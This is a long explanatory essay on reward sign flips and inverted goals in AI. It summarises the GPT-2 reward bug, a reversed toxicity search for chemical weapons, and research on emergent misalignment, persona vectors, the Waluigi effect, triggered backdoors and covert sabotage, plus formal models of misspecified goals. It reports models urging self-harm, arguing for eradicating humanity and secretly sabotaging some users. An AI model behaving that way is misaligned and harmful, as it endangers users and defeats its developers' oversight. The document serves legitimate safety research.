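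The result also depends on the strength of the penalty, β. With β = 2, the reversed model would write the explicit continuation only about 7% of the time, because the penalty would keep it close to the original model. Hugging Face gives the starting value for OpenAI's sentiment runs as 0.15, and at that strength the ordinary continuation would appear about once in 4 billion attempts. Real training doesn't reach the theoretical optimum, but this fits the report that GPT-2 wrote only explicit text.

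In many of the team's runs, a small program raised β when the model had drifted further than intended and lowered it when the model had drifted less. For sentiment, the target was a KL divergence of 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A model that always writes something the original wrote 1% of the time has a divergence of 4.6 nats, well below the target, while one that always writes the gibberish in the table has a divergence of 27.6 nats. With the whole reward reversed, this safety mechanism would have backfired, because more drift would have raised β, and a higher β would have rewarded the model more for drifting.

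### Other mistakes in the same system

Sign errors are easy to make, even for people explaining this system. The paper's formula for training the reward model is labelled as a loss, which training minimises, but it lacks a minus sign. Taken literally, it would teach the reward model to give the labelers' favorite continuation the lowest score. Four years later, Hugging Face wrote the KL penalty with a plus sign, which, read literally, would reward the model for drifting from the original. Both systems trained properly, so the errors were presumably only in the write-ups, where they would do harm only if someone copied them into code.

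Most coding mistakes don't reverse what a model learns. When Hugging Face's engineers gave their software the position of each word in a way it wasn't designed to handle, the model's output collapsed. They also found a problem with the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. Two popular versions add a tiny constant at different points in the calculation, and after two rounds of training one had moved the model about six times as far from its starting point as the other, as measured by an approximate KL divergence. The engineers also suspect that OpenAI's code shuffles its data with the same random seed in every process, which doesn't seem to have stopped it from working. None of these faults reversed the model's learning. They are only a handful of examples from one project, but they fit the hardware experiments, where faults mostly made models worse at everything or made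 no difference.

### A deliberate reversal in drug discovery

About two years after the GPT-2 bug, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, deliberately reversed part of an AI system's goal. The company had built a program that invents new molecules and scores them with predictive models. Normally a molecule scores higher if it is likely to act on the intended target in the body and lower if it is likely to be toxic. After the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to talk about how such tools could be misused, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues tested this by rewarding toxicity instead of penalising it.

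Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reproduce the article that the four published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. In less than six hours on one of the company's servers, the program produced 40,000 molecules that scored within the threshold the researchers had set. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Others were new, and the company's model predicted they would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

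The original score was roughly activity minus toxicity, and the new one was activity plus toxicity. As in the GPT-2 case, the reversal affected one part of the goal but not another that kept the output usable. The researchers had trained the program mainly on drug-like molecules, which chemists can make and the body can absorb, so the molecules it generated tended to share those properties. If the activity term had also changed sign, the program would have searched for toxic molecules that did not act on the target.

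The company had built its toxicity model to keep people safe, but a model that can recognise dangerous molecules well enough to avoid them can also guide a search for them. Similarly, GPT-2 could find the most objectionable text because labelers had taught the reward model what they objected to. Ekins and his colleagues had spent decades using computers to improve health, and admit this kind of misuse had never occurred to them.

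The study is weaker evidence about accidental reversals than about what a reversal can do. The researchers wanted toxic molecules, so besides changing the sign, they chose an activity target and steered the search with a particular known weapon in mind. A one-character error in the company's code would not have done all of that. The toxicity figures are also model predictions, and a molecule scored as deadly might be harmless or impossible to make.

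Opinions differed on how worried to be. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a summary from one researcher's university, describes the article as a "wake-up call" for drug companies. Von Csefalvay's reply, *A different shade of grey* (2022), calls the idea of AI devising chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarks that the world already has enough of these weapons. This dispute is about whether the molecules make anyone more dangerous, and it doesn't settle how well the reversed search worked by its own measure.

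### Reversed rewards since then

No AI laboratory appears to have disclosed a similar reward-sign bug in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence about how often such bugs happen, because developers who catch and fix one have little reason to report it. We know about the GPT-2 case because the team included it among the lessons from their project.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of an online textbook on training models with human feedback, reports that developers now tend to use a small, fixed KL penalty. Many methods for training models to reason use no KL penalty. These methods often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

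Reversing a reward like that has a different effect from reversing a detailed scale of human preferences. If a right answer normally earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the reversed reward favours all wrong answers equally, so a subtly misleading proof earns no more than a blank page. The reversed reward therefore doesn't push the model towards the worst possible answer, and without a KL penalty there is less to keep its writing sensible.

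A reversed reward may not even make the model worse. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on maths problems with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the correct answer, and in some cases with rewards that tended to go to wrong answers. Some models still got much better at maths, seemingly because training drew out skills they already had, whatever the reward was for. A reward that tends to favour wrong answers is not an exact reversal, and the result holds only for some models. But it means that we can't predict how a model will behave from the sign of its reward alone. The formula for GPT-2 describes where training would end up if it worked perfectly, and an actual run may end up somewhere else.

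### What "maximally bad" meant

The GPT-2 bug shows that an ordinary programming mistake can make a working system do the opposite of what it was built to do without making it less competent. How bad the result could get depended on what the reward measured. This reward only scored the mood of passages about two dozen tokens long, with a special rule for offensive content, so "maximally bad" meant the lowest score on that scale.

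Plenty of text more harmful than the model's output would not have scored any lower. Nobody had asked the labelers to flag dangerous advice or convincing lies, so the reward model was not specifically trained to give these low scores, and reversing the reward did not train the language model to write them. The score also did not depend on what happened to anyone after the model wrote its 24 tokens. The labelers were the people most exposed to the output, and they may have spent the night reading it.

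GPT-2 had a reversed score for tone and could only continue a paragraph, whereas the −V agent in the first section has a goal that covers everything people care about and the ability to act on it.

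## Do today's language models contain a goal that could be inverted?

A language model has no line of code that specifies V. The GPT-2 bug reversed the reward in the training program, but the trained model is a very large set of weights, none of which is known to set the direction of a goal. A language model can be inverted only if training has built something inside it that works like a goal.

Two things in today's language models might count as a goal that could be inverted. The first is a consistent ranking of outcomes, which would amount to a utility function even though nobody wrote one down. The second is a character, such as the helpful assistant that developers train most chatbots to play. Further training might replace that character with an unhelpful or malicious one.

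### Do models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a ranking of outcomes in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model many times which of two it would prefer. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that this formula fitted the answers as well as possible:

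P(the model picks x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should pick x about 92% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. One test looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results, as an agent with a utility function would. A linear function could predict the utilities from the network's internal activations as it processed a description, so those activations contain some information about the ranking.

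Replacing every μ with −μ would leave the ranking just as consistent, so consistency isn't evidence that a ranking is good. The rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found were clearly not V. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The negative of such a ranking would be very bad in some respects, but it wouldn't be −V.

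Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models ranked these futures lower when the original preference was strong. These rankings are stated preferences, and the researchers don't claim that current models resist having their values changed.

It is less clear whether the rankings influence anything else a model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But answering such a question is still stating a preference. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the ranking procedure on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked each model to write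 essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking.

A model that cared about these outcomes should have written better when the prize was one it ranked highly. Judges who didn't know the prize preferred the high-ranked version 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The test could detect differences in effort, because urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time. When the prize was a generally harmful cause, models wrote somewhat worse than with no prize, winning 40.5% of comparisons. So the models did respond to what their work would fund, but the response looks more like a trained aversion to obvious harm than a fine-grained utility function.

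Stated preferences can also depend heavily on wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a group voting problem in two logically equivalent versions. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short answers and in long ones.

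Mazeika and colleagues reduced the effect of wording by swapping the order of the options and averaging over many answers. Averaging is a fair way to find a tendency, but it can make a model's preferences look more settled than they are in any one conversation. On this evidence, large models rank outcomes consistently when asked to choose, but nobody has shown that the ranking directs their behaviour in general. Reversing it might change little beyond their answers to multiple-choice questions.

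### Emergent misalignment

There is stronger evidence that training can change a model's character. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples could make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. A later version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They took models already trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that each contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code.

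*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists example answers in which GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Fine-tuning on secure answers to the same coding requests did not have this effect.

Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking a model eight open questions many times and having a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates and repeats one of the experiments. The last row of the table comes from a follow-up by Turner and colleagues, who used harmful advice instead of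 code.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned share of coherent answers | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | insecure code | about 20% | Betley and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | insecure code | about 50% | Betley and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | insecure code | 4.7% | Betley and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | insecure code | 6.6% | Drake and Eberstadt |
| A model with 14 billion parameters | harmful advice | 40% | Turner and colleagues |

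The models' coherence varied a lot. In Drake and Eberstadt's replication, misaligned answers made up 6.6% of the coherent answers but 4.8% of all answers, which implies that about 27% of the model's answers were incoherent. Turner and colleagues designed their training data to avoid this problem, and their model gave coherent answers 99% of the time. The harmful answers therefore aren't just a by-product of damage to the model, although the two often occur together.

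### Rewarding wrong answers

OpenAI's researchers repeated and extended this work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They tested for misalignment with 44 questions and defined it more strictly, requiring an intent to harm or control people or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Every set of incorrect advice produced broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct advice didn't. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

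One of their experiments closely resembles a sign flip. They trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favours the ones that score well. One grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones. As training with the reversed grader went on, the model became more misaligned on unrelated questions, even though it received only scores and never saw an example of a villain's answer. Later versions also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues measured the last one with less than 5% incoherent answers.

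Reversing a narrow reward can change a model's behavior more broadly. The GPT-2 bug made the model produce what its reversed reward measured. The grader for o3-mini measured whether answers were wrong, not whether they were malicious, but the training also changed how the model answered questions that were not graded.

Before the reversed training, o3-mini often mentioned in its written reasoning that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterward, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona" or referred to characters with names like "AntiGPT".

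### Adding and subtracting a character

Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, can break each list down into a few active components from a large stock, each of which corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. From 2.1 million components, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. They then added each component's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o to see how it answered.

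Of the ten components with the strongest effect, the most powerful is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several others related to sarcasm, including one that responds to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense.

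Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that is an easy way to fit the new examples. These characters also do other bad things, so the model behaves worse even in areas the fine-tuning did not cover.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an online textbook, explains that it needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. The researchers have a model produce answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. If v is the resulting vector and h is the model's activations at some layer, they replace h with

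h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. The sign of α is the closest thing in a language model to the sign in the first section's thought experiment, because a developer who used a negative α to suppress cruelty could strengthen it by dropping the minus sign. But α is in code that somebody has added outside the model, and v describes a trait in the model's answers rather than everything people value.

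The sign of a persona vector also has less predictable effects than the sign of a utility function. In experiments on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, Drake and Eberstadt removed the misalignment direction from a model that gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, and the rate fell to 10%. When they added a direction taken from one model to a related one, 2.83% of the second model's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Both results are consistent with a trait that can be turned up or down, though about half of the misalignment in the first case had some other source.

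In a third experiment, Drake and Eberstadt steered a model's activations away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50% instead of falling. This happened in all three repetitions, and steering in random directions didn't cause it. One possible reason is that training compensated by pushing the weights harder towards misalignment. Chen and colleagues had applied the same logic when they steered towards a bad trait during training, so that training wouldn't build the trait into the weights.

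### Failed replications and rival explanations

Many groups have produced emergent misalignment, but it does not appear consistently. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets under the same conditions. Averaged over the eight models, the original insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Turner and colleagues that, in two families of open models, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for programming. Drake and Eberstadt found it in 3.4% of all answers from a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model when they trained a small set of added weights, but in only 0.3% when they adjusted all the weights on the same data.

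The data don't have to be harmful, either. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on aesthetic preferences and on scatological answers. They found that 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological answers, similar to the rates for some open models trained on insecure code. It's hard to see aesthetic preferences as the opposite of human values. Domingues and colleagues also note that the measured rate changes when different judges or thresholds are used to score the same answers, so small differences between studies mean little.

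One of several alternatives to the villainous persona explanation is that the bad behaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models prompted to act evil. In the trained models, answers became less evil the further a question was from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.745. In the prompted models, the average correlation was −0.082, although it varied widely between models. If the training had given the models a general villainous persona, distance should have mattered as little for them as it did, on average, for the prompted models.

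Another possibility is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions that people had posted online. The most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. They also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how badly it answered different questions afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt tried to separate the two explanations in Qwen2.5. They found a large drift back towards the untrained model, but this also occurred without misalignment, while movement along the persona direction was specific to misalignment.

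How easily emergent misalignment can be reversed is as disputed as its cause. Wang and colleagues reported that training their insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, which makes the change look shallow. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that 40 examples of safe financial advice also seemed to repair Qwen2.5-14B. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they made the lengths equal. Because they used a different model and dataset, this doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result, but it does make that result less certain.

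The model may be imitating bad characters, applying a bad habit too broadly, or losing some of its good behavior. None of these explanations involves a stored goal whose sign has changed.

### The Waluigi effect

In 2023, before any of these experiments, the LessWrong writer Cleo Nardo proposed a reason to expect inversions in language models. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argues, as *thoughts on the waluigi effect* summarises it, that training a chatbot to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The effect is named after Luigi's spiteful counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games.

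The argument starts from the idea that a language model continues a text by inferring what kind of character is speaking. Describing a good character in detail takes a lot of information, but specifying its opposite then takes only a little more. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in the second section relies on much the same fact about rewards. Fiction also makes the opposite somewhat plausible, because many stories contain a character who turns out to have been evil all along, as LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect* page points out.

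Such stories also make it easier to switch from hero to villain than back again. A hidden villain usually behaves well, so good behaviour does little to rule one out, while a hero hardly ever behaves badly. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the speaker being a hero and 1% to a hidden villain, and that a hero writes something cruel in 0.1% of messages and a hidden villain in 10%. After ten kind messages, the probability of a villain drops to about 0.4%. A single cruel message at the start would instead raise it to about 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model could switch to the villain suddenly and then have trouble switching back.

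An undated explainer, *What is the Waluigi Effect?*, argues that the effect, if robust, makes an old and very speculative worry about sign-flipped utility functions more credible. LessWrong's page on the effect counts most "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules, as examples. But a jailbreak shows only that a model can break its rules. The effect also requires that training the model to follow those rules made it easier to get the model to break them. Testing this requires a comparison with a similar model that didn't have that training.

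Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had never had safety training. If safety training made a model easier to turn into its harmful opposite, the safety-trained versions should have become more misaligned than the versions without it. Instead, the two versions of GPT-4o became about equally misaligned, and when o3-mini was trained with the reversed grader, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned.

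*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested the same thing with a more deliberate form of character training. The researchers trained a model to follow a written constitution, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests in one format. It then gave harmful answers in that format nearly as often as gpt-oss-20b, an ordinary open model given the same treatment. Character training offered little protection, but it didn't make the opposite behaviour easier to produce. The character-trained models did show more motivated reasoning when they gave harmful answers.

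Safety-trained models also seem to be bad at playing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) ranked models by how well they played villains in fiction, and found that a model's general ability as a chatbot did not predict its rank well. The researchers attribute the weak performances to safety training. The Waluigi effect predicts the opposite, although playing a subtle villain takes more than a willingness to behave badly.

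*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for something like the effect. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, where the robot protects people. When a prompt contained a cue pointing to the first film, where the robot is a killer, the model adopted the killer's goals. The researchers had not trained it on those goals, which came from what it had already learned about the films.

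Here a model did produce the opposite of the goals in its training data. This supports the weaker claim that a good character and its evil counterpart can be close together in a model, so a small cue can switch between them. It is less evidence that training on good behaviour creates the opposite in general, because this character has an evil double in a famous film and most characters don't. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* makes a related objection that training for a simple trait should not make its opposite easier to get if both are already common in the data.

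Later work suggests that hidden switches of this kind are not specific to the Terminator. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on stories in which one person asks another for help. In 100 of the stories (1.7%), the helper secretly gave bad help to people who behaved in a certain way. In conversations, the trained model then sabotaged 16% of the users who behaved that way and none of the others. A model trained only on harmless stories sabotaged at most 0.9%. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) built a large collection of datasets that change a small model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and 72% of them had the same effect on all five other models tested. The figure was 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict.

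A conditional change like this is harder to catch than the GPT-2 bug, because a developer who tested the Terminator model without the cue would have seen the benevolent goals it was trained on.

### A villain is not a minimiser of V

None of these models is close to being a −V agent, which would plan for the worst outcome it could bring about. A model with a villainous character produces the kind of answers a fictional villain would give. Fictional villains mostly want money, power, revenge or human extinction, and the models' answers describe similar aims. The Terminator in the first film kills people but doesn't torture them. A −V agent would prefer torment to extinction, so it would reject the plan to eradicate humanity that GPT-4o recommended.

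One published example tells a user to electrocute themselves, which is cruel, and another suggests counterfeiting, which is merely illegal. All they share is that a person of bad character might suggest them. Neither treats suffering as an aim in itself, and the standard tests couldn't show whether a model did, because Wang and colleagues' definition counts any intent to harm or control people, along with anything illegal or unethical, and the eight questions of the original test are scored in the same general way.

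Domingues and colleagues measured separate kinds of bad behaviour, which allows a better comparison. They tested for eight: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and sycophancy. If r is how often a model showed a behaviour before the bad training and r′ how often it did afterwards, they calculated

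Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A Δ of 0 means no change, and a Δ of 1 means every answer is as bad as the test can record. A behaviour that rises from 50% to 70% of answers has a Δ of 0.4. If bad training reversed all of a model's values, we would expect a high Δ for every behaviour tested and no loss of ability.

The results were much less uniform. Averaged over the 13 datasets and all eight behaviours, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen figure may only mean that the training method doesn't work well on that model's unusual design. Deception rose in every model, while help with weapons of mass destruction never scored above 0.176. Gemma-4-31B had a Δ of 0.425 for deception but only 0.066 for hostility to humanity. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Control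 models, trained on good answers to the same questions, barely changed.

The share of coherent answers also fell in every model, by as much as 26.5 percentage points. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, lost almost 7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions as well, so some of its apparent misalignment may just be error. Most of the other models kept their abilities nearly intact, so loss of ability can't explain the whole effect.

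Affected models also keep some of their good behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), summarising the *Nature* version of Betley and colleagues' paper, reports that they can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while giving malicious answers to open questions. Rao and colleagues likewise saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests. An agent trying to minimise V would have little reason to refuse such requests, unless it was hiding its aims. Malice also seems harder to train into a model than other faults. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and the evil character carried over to new subjects much more weakly than the other two.

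Even for GPT-4.1, which had the highest rate in the table, about half of the answers were not clearly misaligned. A −V agent would also need to pursue the same aim from one task to the next, and a judge who scores one answer at a time can find it coherent without being able to tell whether the model would do that.

It would also need to know in detail what people value and dread. Today's models are much closer to meeting this requirement, because they learn such things from their training text. Whether developers could keep such knowledge out of an AI is covered in the discussion of safeguards. But the experiments haven't produced a model that persistently uses this knowledge to try to make things as bad as possible.

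## Can a goal that is only slightly wrong be worse than death?

Many mistakes in describing a goal don't reverse it. The designers might leave something out, define a word badly or reward an intermediate step as if it were the final goal, and the AI would still pursue most of what they intended. Some of these mistakes would lead to a dull or empty universe, but others could fill the universe with minds whose lives are worse than not existing.

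### Disturbed minds

In Tomasik's example of such a mistake, which he calls MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong and the brains it builds are a bit abnormal. The creatures might have severe mental illnesses and very bad lives. Tomasik thinks this case is perhaps slightly more realistic than a sign flip, though still too simple.

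For example, suppose the AI counts a mind as happy if the mind says it is happy. It then builds minds that say they are happy. Its goal doesn't depend on how they feel, so their feelings are a side effect of whichever design uses the fewest resources.

Tomasik expects vastly less suffering per unit of resources here than under a sign flip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI can choose from a million designs for a mind, and the amount of suffering varies between designs along a bell curve. A −V agent picks the worst design, which will typically be almost 5 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) worse than average. An AI that selects for something unrelated to suffering will, on average, pick an average design. If it selects for something that has a correlation of 0.2 with suffering, it will on average pick a design about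 1 standard deviation worse than average. A small error can therefore increase suffering without the AI aiming at it, but by much less than a sign flip would.

The total suffering could still be enormous, because the AI was asked for as many minds as possible. Tomasik calls a cosmos full of depression, anxiety and schizophrenia terrifying. By Sotala and Gloor's crude count, it could be worse than an empty universe.

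The kind of error also affects which values are safest to give an AI. Positive utilitarianism, which counts only happiness, does well under a sign flip but badly in a near miss, because the AI's goal would be to fill the universe with happy minds. Negative utilitarianism does best in a near miss because it gives the AI no reason to create minds. Concern for animals could make things worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by Tomasik's rough estimate an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Anyone who values a cow at more than 1/28 of a person would see more suffering in a universe of disturbed cows than in one of disturbed people.

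### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

In MisconfiguredMinds, part of the AI's goal is wrong. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a simpler mistake, in which everything in the goal is correct but some things that matter are missing.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. V rises whenever any attribute rises. A function C measures the resources a state uses up, and because resources are limited, the AI can only reach states where C is at most 0. C also rises with every attribute, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Each attribute k has a floor b_k, the lowest value it can take.

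The designers give the AI a goal of increasing some of the attributes, leave out the rest, and never revise the goal. The AI then changes the world step by step until it has met the goal as fully as resources allow.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal doesn't mention is at its minimum. Suppose the goal doesn't mention clean air, and so neither rewards nor penalizes it, and the final state has more clean air than the minimum. The AI could get a higher score by giving up a little clean air and using the freed resources to raise something the goal does mention, so that state can't be final.

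As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, this may do no harm, since the floor may not be very low. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it does. For any value u, however bad, pursuing the incomplete goal eventually takes V down to u or lower if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete goal of this kind if, for every u, the set of possible states with V of at least u is compact. Here, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. They also prove that the guarantee fails without compactness.

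A fairly natural set of assumptions ensures compactness. V and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Raising an attribute by one unit uses at least some fixed amount of resources. As the attribute increases, each further unit of resources spent on it adds less to V, until the gain shrinks to zero. Many things that people value seem to have diminishing returns of this sort.

### How low the floor is

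Take a world with two attributes, x and y, that can add up to at most 10. Let V be the smaller of the two, so that people need both. The designers mention only x, and the world starts with x = 2 and y = 8.

| x | y | V | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | the start |
| 5 | 5 | **5** | the best possible state |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | back to where it started |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | the end, if y cannot fall below 0 |
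| 110 | −100 | **−100** | the end, if y can fall to −100 |

At first the AI does what its designers wanted, and V more than doubles. It then goes past the best state because its goal gives it no reason to stop there. If 0 stands for an empty world, the same goal with the same mistake leads to an outcome no better than extinction when y's floor is 0, and far worse than extinction when the floor is −100. The floor under V in the first section came from how V scores outcomes, whereas y's floor depends on how bad the world can get.

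(Strictly, this V breaks one of the model's rules, because raising the larger attribute doesn't raise V. Neither result above depends on that rule.)

Changing V shows why the theorem needs compactness. If V were x + y, the state with x = 110 and y = −100 would have a V of 10, as good as any other. A large enough gain in one attribute would make up for any loss in the other, so leaving y out of the goal would do no harm. The damage depends on people being unwilling to trade some things away without limit.

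A less obvious assumption is that lowering an attribute always frees resources, even below 0. This makes sense for money, because an AI can run up debts in one place to spend in another, but less sense for pain. Somebody has to be alive to feel pain, and keeping them alive uses energy and matter that the AI could use elsewhere. If y measures how well people's lives go, the value of y that takes the fewest resources may be 0, with no people at all, even though much lower values are possible.

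Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a content recommendation system, works this way. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and V is the sum of the four. When the goal they give the system includes only the first two, V rises, levels off and then falls. The system eventually does more harm than good whichever two attributes the goal includes.

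But in this example, the resource limit requires the squares of the four attributes to add up to no more than 100. A well-being of −3 uses as much of that limit as +3, and 0 uses none. If the goal is the sum of the two mentioned attributes, the AI does best by raising each of them to about 7.1 and letting the other two go to 0. V is then about 14, compared with a possible 20. The community's well-being falls to 0, but making it negative would not help the AI achieve its goal.

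### One misjudged outcome

A goal can take account of every attribute and still misjudge some outcomes. Neth (2026) criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for leaving out goals that do this by treating the attributes in a simplified way. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports this criticism and studies several broader kinds of error.

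In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and V gives each one a score between 0 and 1. The AI's goal matches V except in a small share of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that if V gives no state a perfect 1, an error in a single state can be enough to drive V to its lowest available value as the AI becomes more powerful. This happens if the goal gives the worst state a 1.

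In their example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. The correct goal, V, gives a score of 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. The faulty goal gives the same scores except for the crash, which it scores 1.0. Twenty switches would have about a million possible settings, so a goal could be right about all but one of them and still give a disaster the highest score. If V gives some outcomes a perfect 1, the faulty goal must also score those lower for the disaster to rank highest, which takes more errors.

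This proves that such goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Suppose an error replaces the score of one of the four railway states, chosen at random, with a random number between 0 and 1. The AI crashes the trains only if the error changes the crash state's score (a 25% chance) and the new score is above 0.9 (a 10% chance), so the chance of a crash is 2.5%. Another 22.5% of the time, the AI picks a safe but slower setting, and otherwise it does what people want. An error that changes only the worst state's score, and raises it above all the others, is almost as special as a sign flip.

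The lowest value in this model is only that of the worst state the AI can reach. That state is a crash in the railway example, and it would be an empty planet in a world where the AI could reach nothing worse.

### Mistaking means for ends

People often choose something unpleasant because of what it leads to. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain to keep their teeth healthy, but an AI that learns from this choice could conclude that the person enjoys drilling. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight confusion of means with ends can lead to the worst possible result.

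The example has three states. In the common state, where the AI normally spends most of its time, the true reward is 0. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1, like the dentist's chair. The terminal goal has a large reward M, but the AI must return immediately to the common state. From the common state, each attempt to move to the instrumental goal succeeds with a small probability ε. Once there, the AI can stay or move on to the terminal goal.

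Let M be 100 and ε be 1/50. The best policy is to keep going round, accepting the −1 each time for the sake of the 100. Its average true reward per step is

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.02 × 99 / 1.04 ≈ 1.9.

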